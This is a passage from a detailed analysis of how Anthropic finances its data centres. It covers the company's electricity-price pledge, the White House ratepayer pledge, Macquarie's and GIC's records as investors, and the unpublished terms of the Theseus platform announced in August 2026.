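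Anthropic also hasn't said who will measure the price increases, beyond "utilities and external experts". Utilities know how much power a site uses and which equipment they built for it, but they also earn a return on that equipment and have a reason to keep a large customer happy. Monitoring Analytics is independent and has already developed a way to calculate this for PJM, though it publishes results for data centres as a whole. Either way, outsiders could check the result only if Anthropic published each site's demand and the assumptions behind the estimate.

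Anthropic's money for grid upgrades reaches consumers through its higher monthly charges, because the regulator takes that income into account when it sets everyone else's rates. There is no similar mechanism for payments to cover price effects. A new data centre in Ohio can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, where the local utilities have no contract with the site's owner or tenant. Anthropic could pay the Ohio utility to credit its customers, but customers in the other states would get nothing. A fair distribution would need the help of PJM or several state regulators.

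Monitoring Analytics prefers to prevent the price increase. According to Utility Dive, it wants data centres to bring their own generation or, if they cannot, buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. Their demand would then have much less effect on other customers' prices, and nobody would need to calculate compensation afterwards.

### When large loads lower rates

More demand can also make electricity cheaper for everyone, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and a large new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants. Data centres are especially helpful because their demand is steady. On average they draw 80% to 90% of their peak demand, compared with 30% to 40% for a household, according to *Beyond the Headlines*, a study by the consultancy E3 (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

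They tested the effect on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in Virginia under GS-5, a special rate that the utility Dominion charges large users. They assumed the grid had no spare capacity, so serving the site would require new generation and transmission. Over the life of the assets, the data centre would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, leaving $37 million to help cover the utility's other costs. This benefit rose to $166 million with cheaper sources of power, but became a $92 million loss with more expensive ones, which other customers would have to cover. CloudHQ, a data centre developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

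The possible savings are greater where the grid has spare capacity. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report an estimate that each gigawatt of new data centres could lower household bills by 1% to 2% at PG&E, a Californian utility that uses only 45% of its grid's capacity. The saving depends on the data centres paying for their own connections.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less, or fall after inflation, in states where demand grew faster. Utilities were spending mostly to replace old equipment during those years, and new customers shared the cost.

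These findings conflict with the PJM figures less than they seem to, because the Berkeley study ends before the large rise in capacity prices. PJM's customers paid more for capacity than for transmission in every month of 2025 from June onward, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

The E3 study by Bertolacini and colleagues also addresses a narrower question, whether a site pays as much as it costs to serve. The costs it lists do not include a higher capacity price for other customers, so a data centre could cover those costs and still raise their bills. A site on a grid with spare power plants and lines might lower bills, in which case Anthropic would owe nothing for price effects.

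### Other companies' pledges and the rules for large users

Microsoft and OpenAI had already made similar promises in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. In a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Google told three senators investigating the issue that it, "not local residents", pays for any new grid infrastructure that its growth requires.

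In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a common pledge at the White House, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. ITPro's *Trump makes AI firms pay for power* links its absence to a public dispute between the company and the US government. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) covers much of the same ground as Anthropic's own promise, with some important differences:

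| | Anthropic, February 2026 | White House pledge, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pay the full cost | Pay the full cost |
| New generation | Work to bring it online | Build, bring or buy it, and pay the full cost |
| Higher prices for other customers | Estimate and cover them until new generation opens | A general aim of protecting consumers, but no set payment |
| If the site uses less power than planned | Not mentioned | Keep paying for the power and equipment provided |
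| Times of peak demand | Cut the sites' own use | Where possible, make backup generators available |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None stated | None stated |

The White House pledge protects other customers better if demand is lower than expected. Companies pay whether or not they use the power, so other customers don't have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. Anthropic goes further on compensation by promising to work out and cover its effect on market prices.

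The White House pledge may also complement Anthropic's promise by covering some of the capacity that Anthropic rents from existing sites. Amazon, Google and xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that built Colossus, have all signed the pledge for their own data centres.

In July the Trump administration added 55 utilities, 106 electricity cooperatives, 28 data centre developers and 23 governors to its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. In *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the White House credits the pledge with large savings. It expects an Indiana utility's arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company, for example, to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. None of the White House's examples involves Anthropic.

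Boak (2026) reports in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that Trump had earlier described the pledge as "PR help" for the companies. Boak also cites a forecast by the consultancy ICF that rising demand could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030.

Utility rates offer more reliable protection because customers have to accept them to get power. Bertolacini and colleagues report that 25 utilities in 19 states have special rates for data centres, and that regulators approved 18 of those rates in 2024 and 2025. These rates typically require a long contract, a minimum payment even if the customer uses little power, and collateral that the utility can keep if the customer does not pay.

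Dominion asks for more collateral from customers without an investment-grade credit rating, in some cases more than the first year's expected revenue. Anthropic had no credit rating when it arranged its chip financing, so a similar rule could be expensive for a Theseus site if the utility's customer were Anthropic or a new, unrated project company.

Oregon requires utilities to charge data centres a separate rate, and Delaware has paused new connections above 25 MW while it prepares one. Where rules are strict, Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades may add little to what the utility would charge it anyway. The promise matters more where rules are weak, and in regional markets, where a state's separate rate cannot easily undo a rise in the capacity price.

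The GRID Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would prevent data centres larger than 20 MW from connecting to the grid unless they showed that they would not raise prices for other customers. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that Congress was still working in July on ways to write consumer protections into law.

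### Enforcement and payments so far

Critics of these pledges doubt that anyone can enforce them. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the industry's assurances "words, not promises". In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Jacobs (2026) argues that no politician or regulator has the authority to keep all data centre costs out of household bills, although he believes that utilities and data centre companies could do it themselves. Federal regulators oversee wholesale markets and transmission while states set retail rates, and some costs reach consumers through gaps between the two jurisdictions.

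The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a critic who accuses companies that signed the White House pledge of opposing state efforts to hold them to it. Anthropic did not sign the pledge, so the accusation concerns other companies.

Outsiders also lack the information to check whether companies are paying. Many data centres buy power under confidential contracts, so consumer advocates cannot see whether the price covers the utility's costs. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the federal Energy Information Administration to make large users report their consumption, the rates they pay and their upfront payments, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Calma noted in *Anthropic says it’ll try to keep its data centers from raising electricity* that Anthropic gave no details of any agreements with energy companies when it announced its promise.

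Dario Amodei told NBC News that Anthropic, rather than the public, should pay for what its models cost, The Decoder reports. In its February statement, the company accepted that "company-level action isn't enough" and called for faster permits, transmission lines and grid connections. It called its commitments a beginning and said it would publish updates. It has not specified a formula, an independent auditor or a way for a household or regulator to make a claim.

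Anthropic repeated the commitment in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Companies can face legal action if they mislead investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic has more reason to take the promise seriously. Ratepayers still have no enforceable contract with the company.

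There is no public record of Anthropic compensating ratepayers for higher prices. This is only weak evidence that it has broken its promise, because most of its dedicated sites have yet to open. Its first Anthropic Direct facility, where it leases the chips itself, started operating only in 2026. But if the promise also covers the effect of planned sites on capacity auctions, some payments could already be due.

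There is more evidence of spending on new power. In November 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $3.4 billion of gas-fired generating equipment, the largest such purchase by an AI company, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre landlord's contract to buy power. That guarantee helps secure electricity for Anthropic's own use and does not compensate other customers.

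A site with its own gas plant needs less from the grid, so it should have less effect on capacity prices and transmission costs. But the plant still emits carbon dioxide. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's total power use, from its own plants and the grid, could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

Gas plants built for data centres can also raise household electricity bills by driving up the price of gas, even where the data centres never connect to the grid. Utilities and power companies use gas to generate 43% of American electricity and pass on much of any increase in its price. AI companies and their suppliers are planning 177 GW of gas plants for data centres, according to Better Data Center Project. Anthropic's promise to cover "demand-driven price effects" does not specify whether it includes higher fuel prices.

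## Macquarie and GIC as data centre investors before Theseus

Macquarie and GIC had far longer experience of renting out data centres than the former bitcoin miners who owned most of Anthropic's earlier sites. Macquarie's funds had just sold Aligned Data Centers, which they had built up since 2018, in a deal worth $40 billion. GIC had backed data centre companies in the United States and Asia. It also owned about 1% of Anthropic, so it will own part of both Theseus and its tenant.

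### Whose money is at risk

Macquarie Asset Management's clients are institutions, governments, foundations and individuals, according to Macquarie (2025). Infrastructure funds appeal particularly to pension schemes and insurers, which owe payments decades from now and want assets that earn income over a similar period. These clients typically commit money when a fund starts. The manager draws on it to buy assets, sells them some years later and returns the proceeds.

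A fund manager normally earns a yearly fee based on the fund's size, plus a share of any profit above an agreed return. If a $5 billion fund charged 1%, the manager would earn $50 million a year however the investments performed. The manager therefore gains from raising large sums as well as from investing them well. The partners have not named the Macquarie funds behind Theseus or published their fees.

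If Theseus loses money, the funds' clients will bear Macquarie's part of the loss. In a notice attached to its announcement of the Aligned sale, Macquarie warned that no company in the group guarantees the performance of such investments or the repayment of clients' capital. The group would lose fees, some of its reputation and any of its own money it had put into the funds.

GIC invests Singapore's public savings, which would bear any losses. It does not have to return the money by a fixed date, so it can keep a building through a bad market when a fund near the end of its life might have to sell. The two owners of Theseus could later disagree if Macquarie's funds want to sell and GIC wants to keep its stake.

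### Macquarie's data centre deals

When a Macquarie fund first invested in Aligned in April 2018, the company had two data centres, in Dallas and Phoenix, with a total capacity of 85 MW. A second Macquarie fund bought a further stake in July 2020. By October 2025, when Macquarie agreed to sell the company, Aligned had 50 sites in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Chile and Colombia. Macquarie described the deal as the largest ever sale of a data centre business.

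The sale of Aligned closed on 20 July 2026 for $40 billion. That figure includes Aligned's debt, so Macquarie's clients received less. Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of capacity by then, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). That is about 75 times its 2018 capacity, but it includes data centres that Aligned had only planned. The price was about $6 billion per gigawatt, half of Epoch AI's figure for the cost of a finished building, which suggests that much of the capacity did not yet exist.

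Anton Moldan, a senior managing director at Macquarie, attributed Aligned's success partly to its stock of land with early access to power. Theseus will also need to secure such land, since it has to find new sites for Anthropic. Aligned also gave Macquarie experience of unusual borrowing. It was the first data centre company to sell a "green" securitisation, a bond that investors buy for its environmental benefits and that the issuer repays from the income of particular assets.

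Macquarie had made another large sale in 2024, when investors bought the Asia-Pacific company AirTrunk at a value of $16 billion, including debt and planned construction. It has also invested in the data centre companies Netrality, VIRTUS, Bohao and Hanam, and in fibre networks and mobile phone towers.

Less than a month after the AirTrunk sale closed, Macquarie agreed to fund Applied Digital, an American cryptocurrency firm that was turning to data centres. Macquarie's funds would pay $2.25 million for each megawatt that Applied Digital leased to a customer, up to $900 million, according to *Macquarie Asset Management to Invest Up to $5B in Crypto Firm* (Caillavet, 2025). The full $900 million was enough for all 400 MW of a campus at Ellendale, North Dakota. It would cover a little under a fifth of the building cost if Ellendale cost as much as Epoch AI's typical site.

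Macquarie had paid $112.5 million when the financing closed in October 2025, about 2% of the $5 billion that news reports gave as the size of the deal. The rest of the first $900 million depended on construction, project loans and further leases, according to Macquarie (2025). Macquarie had the right but not the obligation to invest the other $4.1 billion as Applied Digital found more tenants.

The Applied Digital deal is the closest precedent for Theseus in Macquarie's record. The investment depended on one tenant, the young cloud company CoreWeave, which had leased the whole Ellendale campus. But Macquarie took less risk there than the owners of Theseus will. Its funds received preferred equity, which has a claim on profits before ordinary shares, and Macquarie also lists a 15% interest in the ordinary equity. If Ellendale did badly, Applied Digital's shareholders would lose money first.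 Macquarie's funds and GIC own Theseus, and nobody in the announced structure would lose money before them, except any smaller investors who share the equity.

### GIC's data centre deals

In October 2024 GIC formed a joint venture with the data centre company Equinix and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments. They planned to buy land for several American campuses of more than 100 MW each and eventually build over 1.5 GW, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises GIC on $15 Billion Co-Investment in Digital Infrastructure Platform* (2024). The tenants would be hyperscalers, the largest cloud and technology companies.

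GIC and CPP Investments each took 37.5% of Equinix's xScale joint venture, and Equinix took 25%. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix sets up $15bn JV to build xScale data centers*, the partners expected to raise more than $15 billion, including debt. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, a normal price for buildings without chips. Equinix would not say how long the work would take.

In both the Equinix venture and Theseus, financial investors supply most of the equity and large technology companies rent the buildings. But the Equinix venture can lease its campuses to several hyperscalers, most of which have much longer financial records than Anthropic. Equinix also owns a quarter of the venture, so an experienced operator shares any loss. The Theseus partners have not named an outside operator that has invested in the platform.

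GIC has also backed Vantage Data Centers, which builds large campuses for cloud and AI companies. In September 2025 GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another sovereign wealth fund, led a $1.6 billion investment in Vantage's Asia-Pacific business. Part of the money was for a campus of more than 300 MW at Johor in Malaysia, according to Vantage Data Centers (2025). The campus would bring Vantage's running and planned capacity in Australia, Malaysia, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong to 1 GW. Both funds already owned shares in Vantage.

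In its known deals, GIC has chosen and funded data centre developers, while Macquarie has overseen one developer for eight years, starting with its first two buildings. The Theseus announcement makes a similar distinction, crediting Macquarie with developing, financing and operating digital infrastructure, and GIC with investing in infrastructure generally.

### GIC's stake in Anthropic

GIC joined three of Anthropic's funding rounds in the year before Theseus. Anthropic (2025) listed GIC as a significant investor in the first. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the second (GIC, 2026). The third had four lead investors and six co-leaders, including GIC (Anthropic, 2026).

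| Round | Date | Money raised | Value of Anthropic afterwards | GIC's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Significant investor |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Joint leader |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Co-leader |

By October 2026 GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic and owned about 1% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). A 1% stake was worth about $9.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. The November stock market listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which would make 1% worth $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had reportedly paid.

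The day after the listing, Chris Emanuel, who runs GIC's technology investments, said that GIC was one of Anthropic's largest investors and would keep investing. He described this as "life-cycle investing", meaning that GIC backs a company through several private rounds and stays invested after it lists (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*).

GIC owns a small share of Anthropic compared with Amazon and Google. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Founder LLC would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. GIC therefore has a large investment in Anthropic but little power over how the company is run.

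Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, also took part in the May round. It was among the backers of the group that bought Aligned, according to INREV's *BlackRock consortium buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 billion deal*. Anthropic did not name Macquarie among the investors in its May announcement.

### Owning part of the tenant and the landlord

Unless Anthropic ran into serious trouble, GIC's shares in the company would gain value as it grew, while GIC's data centre investment would earn the agreed rent whether Anthropic grew quickly or slowly.

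| What happens to Anthropic | GIC's shares | GIC's part of Theseus |
|---|---|---|
| It grows quickly | They rise in value | It receives the agreed rent and may fund more sites |
| Its share price halves, but it pays its rent | They lose half their value | It receives the agreed rent, though the buildings may be harder to sell |
| It stops paying rent | They may become almost worthless | It loses income until a guarantor or new tenant pays, and may lose its equity |

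GIC could lose money on both investments at once in the last case, but its shares are likely to be the larger risk for some time. They were worth $15 billion at the listing price. If owners put up 20% of the cost of each building and GIC provides half of that, GIC would have the same amount in Theseus only when the platform had built $150 billion of data centres. At Epoch AI's price, that is more than 12 GW, about 30 times the size of Anthropic's lease at Hawesville.

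As a shareholder, GIC has a reason to help Anthropic get data centres quickly, because a shortage of compute would hold back Anthropic's sales. GIC had also examined Anthropic's business before investing, more closely than an ordinary landlord could, which would have helped it judge whether the company could pay rent for decades.

The advantage became harder to use once Anthropic's shares were publicly traded. A landlord may learn early where its tenant plans to expand or which sites it wants to delay. American law restricts trading on important non-public information, so GIC would need to keep such news from the staff who trade Anthropic's shares.

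GIC's two roles also give it conflicting interests when the parties negotiate rent. If GIC owned half of Theseus, an extra $100 million of yearly rent could bring it as much as $50 million as a landlord. As a 1% shareholder in Anthropic, it would bear only about $1 million of the extra cost. GIC's shares therefore give Anthropic little protection against a high rent, and Anthropic has to rely on competition from other landlords.

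Anthropic can use money from GIC to pay rent that goes back to GIC. Critics of AI financing often object to circular arrangements like this, but this one is small. GIC's $4.5 billion is about 4% of the $108 billion Anthropic raised in the three rounds, so nearly all the money available for rent comes from other investors and from customers.

### What infrastructure investors want

The Next Web describes Theseus as a way to pass the early cost of a data centre to investors who specialise in contracted income. These investors usually buy assets such as toll roads, pipelines and power lines, which are expensive to build but then earn steady payments for decades. A 20-year lease makes a data centre a similar investment. For a pension scheme, it works rather like a bond, but with a higher return because the owner also bears the risks of construction and of finding the next tenant.

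These investors also want income that keeps up with inflation, because pensions and building costs tend to rise with prices. Some infrastructure contracts link payments to a price index, while others raise them by a fixed percentage, apparently 3% a year in Riot's lease at Rockdale. If inflation averaged 5%, rent that rose by 3% a year would buy about 30% less in the twentieth year than in the first. Owners with fixed-rate debt would lose less, since inflation would also reduce the real value of what they owed. The rent terms at Theseus are unknown.

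Much of the profit can come from selling the building, or the whole company, to another fund once it has tenants and the construction risk is over. Debt makes the owners' gain or loss on a sale much larger relative to what they invested. Suppose they build a data centre for $12 billion with $2.4 billion of equity and $9.6 billion of debt. If its value rises by 20%, they can sell it for $14.4 billion, repay the lenders and keep $4.8 billion, twice what they put in. If its value falls by 20%, the sale raises only enough to repay the debt, and they lose their whole investment.

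Macquarie has now sold two large data centre companies in this way, and there are still many buyers. About 88% of institutions that allocate money among funds plan to invest more in AI and data centres, according to a headline carried with Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development*. But many of these buyers already own similar data centres, and if demand for AI fell, they would probably stop buying just when Theseus's owners wanted to sell.

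### One young tenant

Aligned's sites served both hyperscalers and ordinary businesses, so losing one customer would not have emptied every site. Theseus is to build only for Anthropic, at least at first. Its owners can invest across several states and electricity grids, which would reduce the damage from a local construction delay or power shortage but not the risk that Anthropic stops paying.

The tenant, Anthropic, is also signing leases that run much longer than it has existed. GIC noted in February 2026 that Anthropic had earned its first revenue only three years earlier, and a 20-year lease would last almost seven times that long.

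If Anthropic left, the owners would depend on the rent that another company was willing to pay. For the same building, with 1 GW of IT capacity and $9.6 billion of debt at 7% interest over 20 years, debt payments would be about $0.9 billion a year. Rockdale's estimated starting rent of $1.8 million per megawatt would bring in $1.8 billion a year. Half that rent would cover the debt payments but leave nothing for maintenance, changes to the building or the owners' profit. While the building stood empty, the debt payments would still be about $75 million a month.

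Finding another tenant could take time, since Theseus will design each site around Anthropic's needs. The owners of a site with a good grid connection might still recover part of their money, unless demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

### Doubts about the tenant, and the investors' answer

Anthropic's commitments drew debate as its listing approached. In November 2026, Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said the company would have to grow substantially to meet them, EconoTimes reported. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing showed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the Nasdaq index fell about 2.3%, partly because of concern about the cost of AI investment.

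Anthropic was in no immediate danger of missing its rent. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The listing then raised about $81 billion. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly four times the cash and listing proceeds combined. Anthropic will have to pay most of that from future sales, and Theseus's rent will add to whatever it owed before.

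When GIC led Anthropic's February funding round, its head of private equity, Choo Yong Cheen, called the company "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". GIC has invested billions of dollars based on that opinion, but it also profits when others share it, so the statement is weak evidence that Anthropic will keep paying rent for 20 years.

A more practical answer is to pay in stages and only against signed leases, as in Macquarie's deal with Applied Digital. Theseus could work the same way, because its owners will provide equity project by project. If Anthropic's sales slowed, the owners could refuse to fund the next site. They would still own the finished sites and have to repay the debt on them from Anthropic's rent, a guarantor's payments or whatever another tenant would pay.

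## The August 2026 agreement and what it leaves unsaid

The partners announced Theseus in three short paragraphs that gave no figures and quoted no executives. They stated who would own the platform and who would rent from it, but may not have agreed on much more by then. Simpson Thacher's *Macquarie Asset Management and GIC to Form Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), a notice from the owners' law firm, describes a company that its clients had not yet established.

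### What the partners announced

Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus together. The partners did not publish how they will split ownership, so either investor could have control, or neither. Anthropic appears to have no share in the platform, so its influence over the buildings will depend on its leases and any other agreements with the owners.

Macquarie says the two investors will also "fund the majority of the equity for each project". If lenders provided 80% of the money for a site, Macquarie's funds and GIC could keep that promise by paying just over 10% of the cost, or just over 5% if lenders provided 90%.

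All three parties will look for and develop sites. Anthropic's earlier landlords mostly had land and power before Anthropic became a customer, whereas here Anthropic can influence where the sites are from the start. The partners have not explained who pays for sites they investigate and then abandon. They refer only to "new sites", so Theseus will probably not take over buildings that Anthropic already rents, such as Hawesville.

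Theseus will own and operate the data centres. A landlord in this position normally maintains the power, cooling and security while the tenant looks after the computers. Anthropic will rent "data center infrastructure" under "long-term agreements", which could mean ten years or twenty.

The partners will focus on the United States at first, which leaves them free to build elsewhere later. Anthropic has also looked abroad on its own. According to the United States Studies Centre, internal emails of the New South Wales government show that Anthropic was interested in building up to 5 GW of data centres in that Australian state, three times the capacity of all Australia's existing data centres. Olivia Shen, who directs the centre's work on strategic technologies, said that uncertain regulation and local opposition in the United States gave Anthropic a reason to diversify. According to a ServerNews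 headline, Anthropic is also renting a former cryptocurrency mining site in Norway for $10 billion. Neither plan is known to be connected with Theseus, although Macquarie is an Australian company.

The partners expect "thousands of construction jobs and permanent operational roles". It is unclear whether "thousands" applies to both kinds of job, but it probably applies only to construction, because in February Anthropic expected its projects to create thousands of construction jobs and only hundreds of permanent ones. TeraWulf plans to employ about 95 people for 401 MW at Hawesville. At that rate, Theseus would need more than 4 GW of data centres to employ a thousand people itself, though Anthropic's own staff would add to the total.

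Finally, Anthropic will cover electricity price increases that consumers might otherwise face because of the sites, in line with its February promise.

### Two mistakes in the press coverage

According to the announcement, Macquarie and GIC will provide most of the equity. The announcement does not specify where the rest of the equity or any of the debt will come from. Three news reports overstated what it covers. Chief Investment Officer wrote that Macquarie and GIC would own and fund the partnership, The Next Web wrote that Anthropic would not fund the data centres at all, and ServerNews reported that the investors would finance most of each project. Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, correctly refers to the "bulk of the equity".

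The remaining equity could come from other funds, a local developer who contributes land, or a supplier. Google, for example, reportedly expects about 20% of the Hubbard project in return for guaranteeing Anthropic's rent. The announcement also does not rule out Anthropic investing in the sites itself. Anthropic would then share in any rise in the value of the buildings, but if a project failed, it could lose its investment as well as its data centre.

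The other mistake concerns electricity. Anthropic promised to cover only the increase in local bills that its sites cause, but The Next Web's summary, which search engines and social media display with the article, describes the promise as covering "the local electricity bill". If 100,000 households near a site each paid $1,500 a year for electricity and the site raised their bills by 2%, the increase would be $3 million a year, compared with $150 million for the entire bills. DealStreetAsia's *Anthropic gets backing from GIC, Macquarie for new data centres* and Business Standard describe the promise correctly.

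### Whether Anthropic will be the only tenant

The partners call Anthropic the "anchor tenant", a term that usually implies there will be smaller tenants too. But they promise that each facility will be "purpose-built" for Anthropic's needs, and the title of their announcement refers to "dedicated" infrastructure.

Anthropic may fill every site, in which case "anchor tenant" would mean only that lenders rely on its rent. The Next Web describes the data centres as dedicated to Anthropic alone. Alternatively, Theseus may design its sites around Anthropic and rent the remaining space to other companies. Riot's campus at Rockdale already works this way. In January 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to take 25 MW there and may eventually take 200 MW, according to ServerNews, while Anthropic is to rent 191 MW.

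The first interpretation fits the announcement better, since the partners mention no other customer. The wording still lets the owners add one later, perhaps in a separate building on the same campus. A second tenant would provide some income if Anthropic stopped paying, but it would use space and power that Anthropic might want for expansion. It would also complicate Anthropic's promise to cover electricity price increases from "these sites", which could include increases caused by the second tenant's computers.

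### The missing terms

Riot announced its lease on the same day Theseus was announced, and published the capacity, length, total rent and delivery dates. Riot had a specific campus to rent out and, as a listed company, shareholders to inform. Theseus had no announced site and no public shareholders of its own, and Anthropic had not yet listed its shares. The Theseus partners may be keeping their terms private, or they may not have agreed them, because it is hard to set the rent for a building before its site is chosen.

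| Not published | What is known of a similar deal | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | GIC's venture with Equinix expected to raise over $15 billion | Sets how much the owners could lose on one tenant |
| Capacity | 191 MW at Rockdale | Sets how much space the owners would have to fill if Anthropic left |
| Sites | Hawesville came with a working grid connection | Affects the wait for power, local electricity prices and the building's value to another tenant |
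| Opening dates | First 96 MW at Rockdale due in December 2027 | Sets how long the project pays interest before it receives rent |
| Length of lease | Ten years at Lake Mariner, with two optional five-year extensions | Determines whether the rent can repay the debt |
| Rent | An average of $2.4 million per MW a year at Hawesville and Rockdale | Determines how much is left after debt payments, and whether income keeps up with inflation |
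| Exit terms | Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice | Determines whether lenders can count on the rent |
| Buyer of the chips | AI XPV buys them for the Fluidstack sites | Affects whether Anthropic can use a building when it opens |
| Guarantor | Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent | Determines who pays if the tenant cannot, and affects the interest rate |

The length of the lease could matter more than the rent. If the owners of a $12 billion building borrowed $9.6 billion at 7% and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, they would still owe about $6.4 billion after ten years. If Anthropic had signed for only ten years, with the option to stay longer, it could leave then. The owners would need a new tenant, and their lenders would have little reason to extend the loan until they found one. Repaying the loan within ten years would avoid this problem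 but raise the yearly payments from about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion, so Anthropic would probably have to pay a higher rent.

An early exit right can undo the protection that a long lease gives lenders. If Anthropic could cancel a 20-year contract after five years, the contract would be worth little more to a lender than a five-year one, unless Anthropic had to pay a fee large enough to clear the debt. Theseus may also need the right to cancel or renegotiate, for example if a utility cannot deliver the power it promised.

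A guarantor would make the loans cheaper. Each extra percentage point of interest on $9.6 billion costs $96 million in the first year. A 2.75-point gap, like the one in Anthropic's chip financing, would cost $264 million that year, about 15% of a starting rent of $1.8 billion. Macquarie and GIC are wealthy, but neither has offered to guarantee Anthropic's rent.

The choice of chips may affect who will guarantee the rent. Google has supported the rent at sites that will house its own TPUs, and it would have less reason to do so for a competitor's chips. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and has said it expects to develop its own, according to ServerNews. Whoever buys the chips will need about twice as much money as Theseus does. If that purchase fell through, Theseus could finish a data centre and Anthropic would have no chips to put in it.

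The missing terms also make it hard to know which risks Anthropic has passed on. Deals of this kind tend to transfer the risks of construction, power supply and obsolescence to the owners, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic has reached a data-center platform agreement with Macquarie*, a comment from a market news service. But a lease can return some of those risks to the tenant. It can raise the rent if construction costs more than planned, or require the tenant to pay the market price for electricity. At Hubbard, Anthropic reportedly signed contracts to buy power itself. Obsolescence is mainly a risk for whoever owns the chips, which probably won't be Theseus.

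### How the press and analysts received it

Coverage was brief, and much of it repeated the announcement. *MAM, GIC partner to deliver Anthropic data centres at scale* (Talwani, 2026), written for Australian finance readers, kept close to the announcement's wording. Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres* did much the same, though its headline could suggest that the investors were paying the whole cost. No site had been named, so residents and utilities had nothing specific to support or oppose.

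Business Standard wrote that Anthropic had made relatively few high-profile data centre partnerships, while OpenAI's Stargate venture had attracted far more attention. It also described Theseus as part of a rush by banks and institutional investors to finance AI infrastructure. Chief Investment Officer, which covers pension funds and other large investors, cited McKinsey's estimate that global spending on digital infrastructure could reach $7 trillion by 2030.

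The Next Web published the most analysis. It treated Theseus more as a financing arrangement than a construction programme, which is reasonable because the platform has named investors but no named site. It also compared Theseus with Meta's and Google's use of leases and rent guarantees.

Two days after the announcement, Epoch AI published a study of how Anthropic pays for compute, which does not mention Theseus. Investors had already lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and buildings, much of it before the company's sales rose sharply. Epoch AI therefore thought that a shortage of finance was unlikely to hold back AI companies in the near term. If so, Anthropic could probably have financed more buildings without Theseus. The platform's main benefit might then be that a single partner can find land, secure power and manage construction at several sites.

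### What has happened since August

By early December 2026, the partners had not publicly named a Theseus site, chief executive, builder or lender. No building permit, project loan or company registration in Theseus's name had become public. It is therefore unclear whether the venture has bought any land or signed a lease with Anthropic.

Simpson Thacher, the owners' law firm, assigned specialists in mergers and acquisitions, tax, executive pay and employee benefits, competition law and intellectual property. The involvement of pay specialists suggests that Theseus will have its own managers rather than rely entirely on Macquarie's staff. The firm listed nobody from a lending or property team, which fits a company that was still being founded, though another law firm could be handling loans and land.

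Four months without news is not a sign of trouble. TeraWulf took about five months to get from buying the Hawesville site to announcing Anthropic's lease, even though the site already had a substation and power lines. Theseus has to find its sites first. Developers also often buy land and apply for permits through local companies with unrelated names, partly to stop sellers from raising their prices, so Theseus could have begun work on a first site without its name appearing in any public record.

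## Why a company rents its data centres instead of owning them

Investors in buildings accept lower returns than investors in young technology companies, so a landlord may be able to provide a data centre for less than it would cost Anthropic to own one. That is the main financial argument for a venture like Theseus. But much of the saving depends on Anthropic's own promise to pay rent for decades. Getting a building sooner may be worth more to Anthropic than the saving.

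### What a building costs to rent and to own

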